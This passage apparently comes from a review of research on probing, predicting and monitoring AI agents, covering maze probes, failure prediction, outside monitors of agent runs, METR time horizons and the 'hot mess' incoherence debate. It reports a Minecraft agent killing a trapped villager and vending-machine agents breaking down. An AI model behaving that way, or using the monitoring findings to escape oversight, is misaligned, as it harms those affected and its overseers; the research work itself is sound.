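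In 11 × 11 mazes, a linear probe identified 39% of cells correctly, while a small neural network probe identified 76%. Even the neural network probe identified walls poorly and spread its predictions for the agent and the goal over several neighbouring cells. Its top prediction for each was still less than two steps from the true position on average, even in the largest mazes. The probe identified about 75% of cells correctly before the reasoning and about 60% afterwards.

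A probe trained to predict the model's next ten moves from its internal activity got the first move right 66% of the time using activity from after the reasoning, and 42% using activity from before it. The earlier activity was better for predicting the first five moves together, but the probe got all five right only 7% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the wider map to the immediate choice. They compare these figures with random guessing, which would get five moves right 0.1% of the time. A fairer baseline would guess from typical routes, since routes through a maze often repeat the same move.

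They also used the decoded maps to explain the model's mistakes. On average across maze sizes, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the decoded maze. They attribute many of these errors to an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

That explanation is plausible, but the probe's errors could produce some of the same effect. Depending on the size of the maze, 61% to 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the real maze. Overall, the real maze accounted for 87% of the model's moves and the decoded map for 83%. If the decoded map accurately showed what the model believed, we would expect it to account for more of the moves than the real maze did.

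The interventions gave a less clear result than in Sokoban. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of mazes that required different moves because the agent or the goal was in a different position. They then used activation patching, which copies the model's internal activity on one maze into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once did change it, at least when done at the maze's text or just before the answer. But replacing every layer's activity at the maze's text is close to giving the model a different maze, so it does little to locate a map or a plan. Single-layer copying may have failed because the model spreads the information over many layers, so that editing one leaves copies intact in the others.

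The model also seems to be drawn to keys, a tendency that these probes did not look for. When a maze contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts. When two equally short routes led to the goal, it took the one with the key 67% of the time. Unlike Langosco and colleagues' agent, which learned to value keys from its reward, this model was never rewarded for keys in the mazes. The researchers suspect that it learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

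### When part of the world is hidden

Sokoban and the language model's mazes are both fully observable, so this causal evidence of planning does not come from a partially observable task. Arghal and colleagues also tried mazes in which fog covered every cell the agent had not yet seen. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps unnecessarily and walked towards known dead ends, even with its full history available. A stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, had similar problems. The researchers left these mazes for later work because they couldn't tell whether the agent lacked the ability to reach the goal or wasn't pursuing it. Fox and colleagues' results with a searchable log suggest that newer models may do better.

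Hidden information also makes plans harder to probe. Bush and colleagues labelled each square by what the agent later did there. If the agent plans to go left, discovers a wall and goes right, this method would label its original plan "right". A probe could then fail to find a plan that the agent had. An experimenter could avoid this by testing only episodes in which the agent discovers nothing that would change its plan, but in NetHack such episodes would be short.

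Minecraft is partially observable, and its tasks can have long horizons and sparse rewards. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examines the network of VPT, an agent that learned to play Minecraft from videos of human players. When VPT succeeds in making a diamond pickaxe, it takes 3 to 10 minutes, or 3,600 to 12,000 steps. Its transformer can attend to only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds.

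To see how the agent keeps track of the long task, the researchers measured attention, the weight the network gives to each earlier frame. The agent attended mostly to the last few frames and to some older ones, such as one with a message about a new stone pickaxe. The researchers suggest that the agent uses the older frames to identify which stage it has reached, but describe this as speculative. When they erased its memory at every step, the agent could barely chop a single log and never crafted anything.

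They also set 8,192 individual outputs of the attention layers to zero, one at a time, on each frame of a 15-second recording. The changes affected the agent's choice only when it was already uncertain, and had no effect when the probability of attacking was near 0% or 100%. A part of the network can therefore appear irrelevant if it is tested only when the agent is nearly certain, even though it matters at other moments.

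Jucys and colleagues noticed that the VPT agent sometimes attacked villagers in brown clothes who stood under leaves, apparently because it mistook them for tree trunks. When they kept a villager in place with invisible blocks, the agent punched it to death in about 30% of episodes. When they blocked any attack to which the agent assigned a probability below 99%, it left the villager alone and still made a wooden pickaxe, but got stuck when it tried to dig through the grass.

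## Experiments on predicting an agent's actions and outcomes

An observer can test an explanation of an agent by using it to predict what the agent will do. The observer might predict the agent's next few actions, an event such as entering a certain room within the next hundred steps, or whether the episode will end in success. An observer can be good at one of these and bad at another. In the T-maze, an agent that always turns left is completely predictable in its actions, but it succeeds only half the time, so an observer who hasn't seen the sign can only guess the outcome. A strong Sokoban player will almost certainly solve the puzzle, but there are often several ways to solve it, so the player's next five moves are harder to predict than its success.

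### Five moves ahead in Sokoban

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compares four agents that play Sokoban with four boxes. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly by trying out sequences of moves in a learned world model before each move. MuZero uses a hand-designed search procedure, while Thinker learns how to use the model. The third agent is a DRC, the type of network in which Bush and colleagues found plans. Chung and colleagues call it an implicit planner because it behaves as if it plans, although it has no built-in world model or search procedure. The fourth, IMPALA, is a model-free agent that shows no sign of planning.

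For each agent, the researchers trained a separate predictor network on up to 50,000 of the agent's recorded moves. The predictor predicted the agent's next five moves, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. In a second task, the researchers coloured a random empty square blue, which did not affect the game, and the predictor estimated whether the agent would stand on that square within five steps.

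A baseline predictor received only the current board and the agent's current move. Another predictor also received the agent's inner state. For MuZero, this was the sequence of moves its search had visited most often, and for the DRC and IMPALA, it was the network's activity.

Access to the plan raised the accuracy of predicting MuZero's next five moves from 40% to 87%, and Thinker's plans helped about as much. The predictions aren't perfect because MuZero searches again before every move and may choose different moves. If errors are independent, a predictor with the same accuracy per move would get all of the next 100 moves right only 6% of the time.

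For the DRC and IMPALA, using the network's activity improved move prediction only moderately. This is weak evidence of planning, since prediction improved for IMPALA too. The activity may simply represent the board in a form that is easier for the predictor to learn from.

The activity did not help at all with predictions about the blue square. Chung and colleagues suggest that these agents ignore the square because it doesn't affect their reward. If so, an observer may find no information in the network about events that are irrelevant to the agent's reward. The explicit planners' plans did help, probably because the researchers had trained the world models to reproduce the whole board, including the blue square.

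### When the simulation is wrong

An observer can also put a copy of the agent in a learned world model and watch what it does there. Chung and colleagues did this for the DRC and IMPALA. They let each copy play five steps and gave the result to the predictor. This predicted both the moves and the blue square even better than reading the explicit planners' plans did. The world model was nearly exact, so the copy faced almost the same boards as the real agent.

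The researchers then made an accurate world model harder to learn by shrinking the model, replacing a random quarter of the agent's moves with doing nothing, or displaying the character up to one square from its true position, which made the task partially observable. Accuracy in predicting the agent's next moves generally fell more when using simulation than when using plans.

Errors in the simulated boards help explain why. The small model let the agent push a box through a wall. With the displaced character, the model's predicted images left the character out. The agent never saw such images in training, so its simulated moves are a poor guide to its real ones. Random interruptions cause a different problem, because a simulation in which every move takes effect will match five real steps only 24% of the time (0.75⁵).

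Plans are less sensitive to these errors because MuZero's search needs good estimates of reward, not accurate images. The agent can also still follow a plan made with a poor model. For the blue square, neither method was consistently more robust, since a plan can't predict a visit to a square that the world model has lost.

The displaced character is a mild form of partial observability, and the experiment doesn't show how well either method would work in NetHack. All four agents played badly in that version, and the world model received only the current image, so it couldn't use earlier images to locate the character. In NetHack, the world model would also have to generate the unexplored parts of the level. Repeated simulations could generate different versions of those parts and be used to estimate how often each outcome occurs, but Chung and colleagues used a deterministic model and a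 single simulation.

### Asking an agent how confident it is

People who run language-model agents often want to know whether a run will fail, because stopping it early saves money. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the agents' own uncertainty predicts failure. Five models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, answered difficult questions by searching the web and reading pages, with up to 80 tool calls per question. The agent reported its confidence, from 0 to 100, at every step. The researchers also calculated several measures of uncertainty from the probabilities the model gave to the words it produced.

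They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run shows more uncertainty than a randomly chosen successful one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. After the agent had finished, its stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, no measure averaged above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining the measures did not help.

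An AUROC of 0.60 is of little use for stopping runs. Flagging every run with confidence below 90 at the halfway point would have caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 62% of all runs.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal largely to path switching, where the agent abandons one line of search for another. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, reporting confidence of 70 and then 65, but found the right man only after adding the Nobel Prize to its search. Its early confidence therefore applied to a search it later abandoned. On BrowseComp, the hardest of the three question sets, the agent switched at least once in 87% of runs and averaged 8.5 switches per run. Confidence became much more informative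 after the last switch, on both easy and hard questions.

The wording of the question may also matter. In the main experiment, the agent rated its confidence that the current step would find useful information, which is different from its chance of eventually answering correctly. Two other versions of the question asked whether continuing on the current path would lead to the right answer, and they produced the same pattern in the one model tested. But neither version asked the agent to allow for changing its path, and an agent could correctly judge its current search hopeless while still expecting to succeed by changing path.

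Early prediction was better in two other conditions. In one, a second model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's runs up to a given point and looked for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. In the other, GLM-4.7 reported its confidence on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The table gives the AUROC at three stages.

| Signal and task | 50% of run | 70% of run | End |
|---|---|---|---|
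| GLM-4.7's own confidence, web research (BrowseComp) | 0.560 | 0.584 | 0.933 |
| GLM-5.1 as outside monitor, same task | 0.680 | 0.727 | 0.806 |
| GLM-4.7's own confidence, Terminal-Bench | 0.717 | 0.716 | 0.789 |

Li and colleagues also found that, for a similar number of steps, restarting the agent when its final confidence was low produced more correct answers than making it reconsider whenever its confidence dropped during the run. All of these stages are fractions of the finished run, though, so someone watching a live agent doesn't know when it is halfway.

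### Recovering the outcome from the agent's actions

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) used only the agent's actions and observations, not its confidence, to predict whether a run would succeed. The three benchmarks covered customer service, calling software functions, and diagnosing simulated patients. Three models attempted each task 50 times, and the researchers kept only tasks that a model sometimes completed and sometimes failed. The predictor therefore had to distinguish successful runs from failed ones on the same task, and couldn't do well just by recognising hard tasks.

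An existing text model converted each action and observation into a list of numbers. Simple classifiers trained on about 33 labelled runs of a task then predicted whether that task's other runs had succeeded, with average AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.95 depending on the benchmark and model. Adding the agent's private reasoning, which was tested for one model on one benchmark, didn't improve the result.

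They then trained a network, Precog-RM, that needs far fewer examples of a new task. It represents each run as a point and averages the points of a few successful runs and a few failed ones. If a new run lies at distance d₁ from the average success and d₀ from the average failure, its predicted chance of success is

$$\hat p = \frac{e^{-d_1}}{e^{-d_1}+e^{-d_0}}$$

For distances of 1 and 3, this gives 88%. The network works on runs by a model that wasn't in its training data, but on a new benchmark it did no better than an untrained network. It also doesn't use the order of the steps, because including that information made it perform worse in tests. It can therefore detect a failing run from what happened in it without representing how one step led to the next.

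Gill and colleagues also trained a version of the predictor that reads a run in progress, rather than a complete one, and makes a prediction only when it is confident enough. With a 90% confidence threshold, it stopped 45% of customer-service runs early and predicted 84% of those correctly. For function calling, it stopped 37% early and predicted 90% of those correctly. These accuracies are hard to interpret without a baseline, because a task could qualify with only five successes or five failures in 50 runs, and always guessing the more common outcome on such a task would be right 90% of the time.

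On the medical benchmark, early predictions were close to chance. At a threshold of 80%, the predictor stopped a quarter of the runs, although Gill and colleagues credit it with abstaining on this benchmark. They suggest that the agent can often reach the diagnosis from its own medical knowledge, so its questions and tests provide little evidence.

### Judging an action before and after its consequences

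An observer may want to know which actions helped as well as how the run will end. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this with decision models, which answer a question by giving a probability to each option instead of writing text. Six models both chose actions and judged them in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with at most 30 actions per episode.

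The models often failed when one step had to come before an easier one. For example, when told to put a heated mug on a table, a model standing at the table with a cold mug tended to put it down without heating it. In such situations, a decision model called JEV gave the premature step a 64% probability and actions towards the necessary step 15%. When the researchers asked only for a heated mug, JEV gave the necessary actions 78%. This resembles the knowing-doing gap that Paglieri and colleagues found in NetHack.

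The same models scored actions more accurately when their input included later events. In one run, the agent put a cold mug in a cabinet, took it out again, heated it and put it back. Given only the events up to each action, JEV scored the premature placement at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. Given the whole run, it scored the placement at 0.60 and opening the microwave at 0.76.

The whole run also includes its outcome, so a judge shown all of it could give every action in a successful run a high score. This happened when Liu and colleagues asked, for each action, whether the task would succeed after it. With the whole run visible, JEV gave an average score of 0.63 to actions that completed a sub-goal and 0.58 to actions that changed nothing. When they asked whether the action had helped, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30.

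The better judgments were also more useful for training. A small model trained by RL completed 82.9% of ALFWorld tasks when JEV scored its actions in hindsight by whether they had helped, and 69.3% when JEV answered the question about success. Training with rewards for the outcome alone gave 72.8%, though Liu and colleagues took that figure from an earlier paper. JEV itself completed only 42.9% of the tasks.

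### Whether these results conflict

Li and colleagues conclude that early uncertainty can't predict failure, while Gill and colleagues predict many outcomes before the run ends. This is partly because the tasks differ. A web search doesn't change the environment, so an agent can recover from a bad start by searching for something else. In the customer-service tasks, success depends on the final state of a database, and a wrong entry may be hard to undo.

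The Terminal-Bench result supports this explanation, because the model and the type of signal stayed the same and only the tasks changed. Agents switched paths in 50% of runs on Terminal-Bench, where commands can alter files, compared with 87% on BrowseComp. The medical benchmark also fits this explanation, since questioning a patient rarely removes other options, but it fits the researchers' own explanation equally well.

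But the tasks can't be the whole explanation, because the outside monitor beat the agent's own confidence on the same web-research runs. Gill and colleagues also gave their predictor labelled runs of the same task and allowed it to abstain, whereas the confidence measures had to rank every run. Accuracy on selected runs also isn't comparable to AUROC on all runs. Applying both methods to the same runs of both kinds of task would show how much each difference matters.

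The work on hindsight is compatible with both results because it concerns what an action contributed. Judgments made without hindsight were also useful, since training with them brought the small model to 78% or 79% on ALFWorld, depending on the question.

### Forecasters trained on a model's reasoning

A predictor trained on one particular model can detect patterns that a more capable reader would miss. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained forecasters to read a single answer by a language model, together with its written reasoning, and predict both how often the model would give the same answer if asked again and how much the answer depended on each part of the question. They obtained the correct values by running the model ten times on each question, and ten more times with each part removed.

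Each forecaster started as a copy of the model whose behaviour it had to predict. The researchers compared the forecasters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same material without this training. For Qwen3.5-2B, the table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual values, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation.

| Reader | Same answer if asked again | Dependence on parts of the question |
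|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.740 | 0.653 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.267 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.224 | 0.417 |

Levy and colleagues conclude that the reasoning contains information that ordinary reading misses. That seems right for repeated answers. With another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, removing the reasoning from the forecaster's input lowered the correlation from 0.568 to 0.316. They write that removing it also substantially hurt performance on the second task, but the correlation for that task fell only from 0.723 to 0.714. The forecaster evidently learned most of what it needed for the second task from the questions and answers.

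The forecasters also depended on the test data resembling their training data. When the researchers tested them on a new dataset without further training, the correlation for repeated answers was between 0.005 and 0.242.

All of these tasks are reasoning problems: mathematical word problems, factual claims and logic puzzles. The model receives the whole question at once, and nothing it writes changes its later input. An agent in NetHack keeps receiving new observations that depend partly on its own actions, so these results don't show that a forecaster could predict its behaviour. The training data would also take much more compute to generate, since each example would require replaying a long game several times.

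### Whether explanations help people

Researchers have also tested whether explanations help people predict an agent's actions. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, had 124 people watch an RL agent play a simple strategy game. None studied computer science or had taken a course in AI. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which of four objects the agent would attack, then saw what it did.

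One group received no explanation. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's estimates of future reward. A third saw bars that split the agent's expected score for each action into types, such as damage to enemies and damage to friends. The last group saw both the maps and the bars.

At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw none (p = 0.005). We calculate from the published statistics that the explanations accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores between these two groups. The bars also showed that the agent wrongly expected large penalties for harming friends even when it attacked enemies. Only eight people noticed this, and all had seen the bars.

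Better descriptions of an agent don't necessarily come with better predictions of its choices. Anderson and colleagues found that the share of people who predicted the agent's choice correctly varied a lot from one decision to the next, and they found no evidence that any group improved over the 14 decisions.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a clearer effect on prediction. People saw part of an agent's path and predicted its next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high with explanations that a language model produced by the paper's method as with no explanation or with two simpler kinds. If 40% of people would otherwise have been right, fourfold odds would raise that to about 73%. The study found no significant difference between these explanations and ones written by human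 experts.

Summaries of a whole policy may also help. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about how several agents coordinated their tasks. They did better with the paper's summaries than with a separate diagram of each agent's policy. But the questions were about the agents' general strategy, which is easier to summarise than what an agent will do after a thousand steps in a world it has only partly seen.

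## How errors and differences between runs grow with task length

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. It then completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. If p is the accuracy per step, the number of steps that the agent can complete with probability s is

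$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent with 99% accuracy per step completes 69 steps half the time, while one with 99.9% accuracy completes 693 steps half the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to argue that an improvement too small to matter on a short test can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time. If the chance of failing is the same in every minute of a task, an agent has a half-life h, like a radioactive isotope, and completes a task of length t with probability

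$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Under the half-life model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time at some length will succeed at three such tasks in a row 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time, so the length it completes 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it completes half the time. The exact ratio is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322 for any half-life, which makes the model easy to test.

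### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long people take to do it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits a curve of success rate against task length, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%. A five-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people five hours, and the agent may need much more or less time.

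The same curve gives the 80% horizon. Under the half-life model, it should be 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter. The table compares the prediction with published figures for three of Anthropic's models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's original set of tasks. The 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from a second-hand report, Blockchain News' *claude mythos hits 3 hour metr horizon*.

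| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon reported | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | At least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | At most 0.19 |

All three models fall short of the prediction, Opus 4.5 by a factor of more than three, but the figures for individual models are very uncertain. METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results gave little evidence of where its limit lay.

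METR added longer tasks in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If a working week here means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 13 hours. The results so far suggest the true 80% horizon is lower.

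*Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus, 2026) argues that we can learn nothing about reliability from a 50% success rate. That is too strong, since the 80% horizon has grown at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, but Marcus is right that METR has no good data for success rates of 95% or 99%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that even the 80% horizon is misleading outside benchmarks. It reports that the 80% horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

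### Differences between tasks, and recovery from errors

The half-life model can fit each task in a collection and still not fit the average over the collection. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. Averaged over both kinds, the agent's 50% horizon is about 97 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The hard tasks bring the average success rate below 80% at short task lengths, while the easy ones keep it near 50% over a wide range of longer lengths.

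Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In February 2026, he withdrew the constant rate of failure in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the rate to change:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/c)^k}$$

Here c sets the length scale. If k is 1, this is the half-life model, and if k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the ratio is 0.15 and the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, which is closer to the reported 27 minutes but still too long. Ord found the Opus 4.5 result puzzling and suspected noise. He also points out that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on this curve as on METR's, and that we can't determine from the data which curve is right.

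Recovery from errors can explain the gap only if it gets better or worse during the task, for instance because the agent gradually learns how a program works. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten. Only one step in a thousand is then fatal, and the agent's half-life rises from 69 steps to 693. But the ratio stays at 0.322, because the chance of a fatal error is still constant. Ord took the good fit of the half-life model as indirect evidence that agents recover badly from earlier mistakes. This evidence seems weak to us, since an agent that repairs most of its mistakes can fit the model just as well.

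It is also doubtful that single errors are usually fatal in METR's tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's statement that very few of its tasks are punishing. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs by older and newer models and found that the newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. The agents still struggled when they had to seek out relevant information themselves, which is a difficulty of partial observability. In NetHack, by contrast, death is permanent, so the same agent could have a very different success curve there.

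### What repeated runs add

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that we cannot tell from METR's curve whether the rate of failure falls during a task. In the example with hard and easy tasks, the rate is constant within every task but appears to fall in the average curve. Zhao shows that a rate that rises within tasks can also produce the same curve.

Repeated runs can help distinguish these cases. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate z. One run of a task of length t succeeds with probability e^(−zt), and two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2zt), which is also the chance that one run succeeds at a task twice as long. This holds for every z, so it holds for any mixture of hard and easy tasks, provided the mixture is the same at every length. If two runs at one hour both succeed as often as a single run at two hours, the data fit a constant rate.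 If both succeed more often than that, the rate rises within tasks, and if less often, it falls.

Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model whose 95% interval clearly indicated a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's first release, the intervals indicated a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times to exclude faults that a batch of runs might share. In the newer release, the same comparison indicated a rising rate for three of five models. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the intervals indicated a rising rate for none of the ten strongest models.

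These results depend on assumptions that the data cannot verify, in particular that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. If the difficulty of tasks for AI grows faster than the time people need to do them, the rate would appear to rise even if agents never got worse during a run. Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task at several lengths. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, though Zhao reports checking the proofs and results.

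The runs show that agents are more consistent than they would be if each run were independent. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of cases, a model either succeeded in all of its runs on a task or failed in all of them, compared with about 60% expected under independence. Another analysis that Zhao cites found that the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for succeeding once. With a constant failure rate, it would be four times shorter. Requiring an agent to succeed every time therefore shortens the horizon less than the half-life model suggests, but retrying after a failure also helps less. The best-of-five scores in NetHack don't penalize failed runs, so they don't measure this kind of reliability.

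### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues studied errors in a task that is difficult only because it is long. They gave language models a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words determined each step, so the model did not have to plan, and it needed no knowledge beyond the dictionary. The task therefore isolates execution, the ability to carry out steps that somebody else has chosen.

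All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best of the smaller models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its error rate were constant, this would mean an accuracy of about 95% per turn, well below its accuracy on the first. Measured accuracy on individual turns did fall as the task went on.

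Either the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it might have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were almost perfectly accurate. The more errors the researchers inserted, the worse the models did, and using larger models did not prevent this. The researchers call this effect "self-conditioning". They suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a series of errors with another error.

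Self-conditioning can't cause the first mistake in a run, because the history contains no mistakes until then, so it doesn't affect the success rate in tasks where one mistake is fatal. It matters in tasks where the agent can recover, because each mistake makes another more likely just when the agent needs to be accurate. Sinha and colleagues also report the effect in more realistic tests, including the household simulation ALFWorld.

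Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason were equally accurate on turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trained them to aim for the correct answer instead of the most likely continuation. It may also be because the harness deleted their earlier reasoning, so they started each turn fresh. Deleting older turns also helped models that did not reason, but telling them to check their answers did not solve the problem.

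Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, even very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, also with reasoning. If the error rate is constant, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 9,750 steps. But a model can add numbers in any order, so each of the 2,176 steps does not necessarily depend on the one before it.

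Today's strongest agents reason before they act, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for them than for the models in which the researchers found it. But deleting an agent's earlier reasoning does not help on every task. It hurt GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, where, unlike in the addition task, the agent had to discover the rules.

### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Two agents with the same failure rate can fail very differently. The CoinRun agent that ran through the wall in all 114 trials failed in the same way every time, while another agent might make a different mistake in every run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this difference by splitting a model's error into two parts:

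$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between runs. Suppose an agent's code passes an automatic test with probability q. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 1 − q, made up of a squared bias of (1 − q)² and a variance of q(1 − q). Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, which here equals q, the chance that a new run would pass the test after one run has failed it. An agent that always fails the test has an incoherence of 0, and one that passes nine times in ten has 0.9.

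The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models at least 30 times per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, where an agent has to fix bugs in real software. On every task, the models were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions.

Those questions were also harder, so difficulty might explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared long and short runs on the same question. The longer runs were more incoherent but about equally accurate. Differences between questions can't explain this result, but a model may reason for longer because it is already unsure, in which case the length doesn't cause the incoherence. Telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced the incoherence of all but one of them, which fits that explanation.

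Larger Qwen3 models became more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. Averaging works better for questions than for actions, because an agent can't average over several attempts once it has sent an email or drunk a potion.

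Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is likely to fail more like an industrial accident than like a system consistently pursuing the wrong goal. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, replies that larger models were more coherent in most of the experiments. He also objects that the measure doesn't show whether a system pursues a goal, since a model with tiny errors can be highly "incoherent" if those errors are variance, and a rock is perfectly coherent. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which sorts questions by the length of reasoning, is not enough to support the conclusion. Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

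The objection to the measure seems right to us. An agent that pursues the wrong goal and reaches it half the time would have high variance, as would one that pursues the right goal but often makes mistakes. The tasks were also poorly suited to finding wrong goals, since the researchers believe the tasks involved no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They expect bias to dominate where there is such a mismatch. The results are more useful as a warning against explaining an agent's failure from a single log, because in a long task the next run may well fail for another reason.

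This is compatible with the consistency in METR's data, because METR records only success or failure. An agent that fails eight times with eight different bugs counts as perfectly consistent.

### Running a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a language model runs a simulated vending machine. The individual tasks, such as ordering stock and setting prices, are easy, but the agent has to keep doing them for a long time, and its performance often deteriorates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. In some of these, the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and it rarely recovered.

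Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when the agent broke down and when its context window filled up. This is evidence against the simplest memory explanation, that the agent broke down because earlier information had dropped out of its context, but memory may still be involved. An agent that wrongly believes its goods have arrived can keep acting on that belief while the mistake is still in its context, as in self-conditioning. Deleting the mistaken message from a saved run and letting the agent continue would test this.

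Small differences between runs can also grow in a business. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that a seller's decisions affect its stock and cash long afterwards. An agent that misses one delivery has less to sell, and then less money for the next order. One extra mistake in one run can therefore leave two runs of the same model with very different results.

The current version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year. In its Arena, several agents compete, each running one machine. An agent's result there depends partly on its competitors, so differences between its runs no longer measure only its own consistency. *AutoVend* also notes that final results show little about why an agent succeeded or failed, and describes how newer benchmarks trace gains and losses to particular actions.

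## Single long runs in Pokémon and Minecraft

Researchers can repeat a short task dozens of times, but a Pokémon game can take a language-model agent hundreds of hours, so there is often only one recorded run of a given model. Thousands of people may have watched that run live on a streaming site.

If the game's log shows that an agent finished without help, that one run proves such an agent can finish the game, even if later runs fail. A full record also shows how the run unfolded, including where the agent lost time and what it had written in its notes by then.

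One run can't show how often the same thing would happen. A successful run could come from a setup that fails 95% of the time. Publicity adds to the problem because people are more likely to hear about unusual runs. If 20 people each stream a run, and some strange behaviour has a 5% chance of appearing in each, there is a 64% chance that it appears in at least one.

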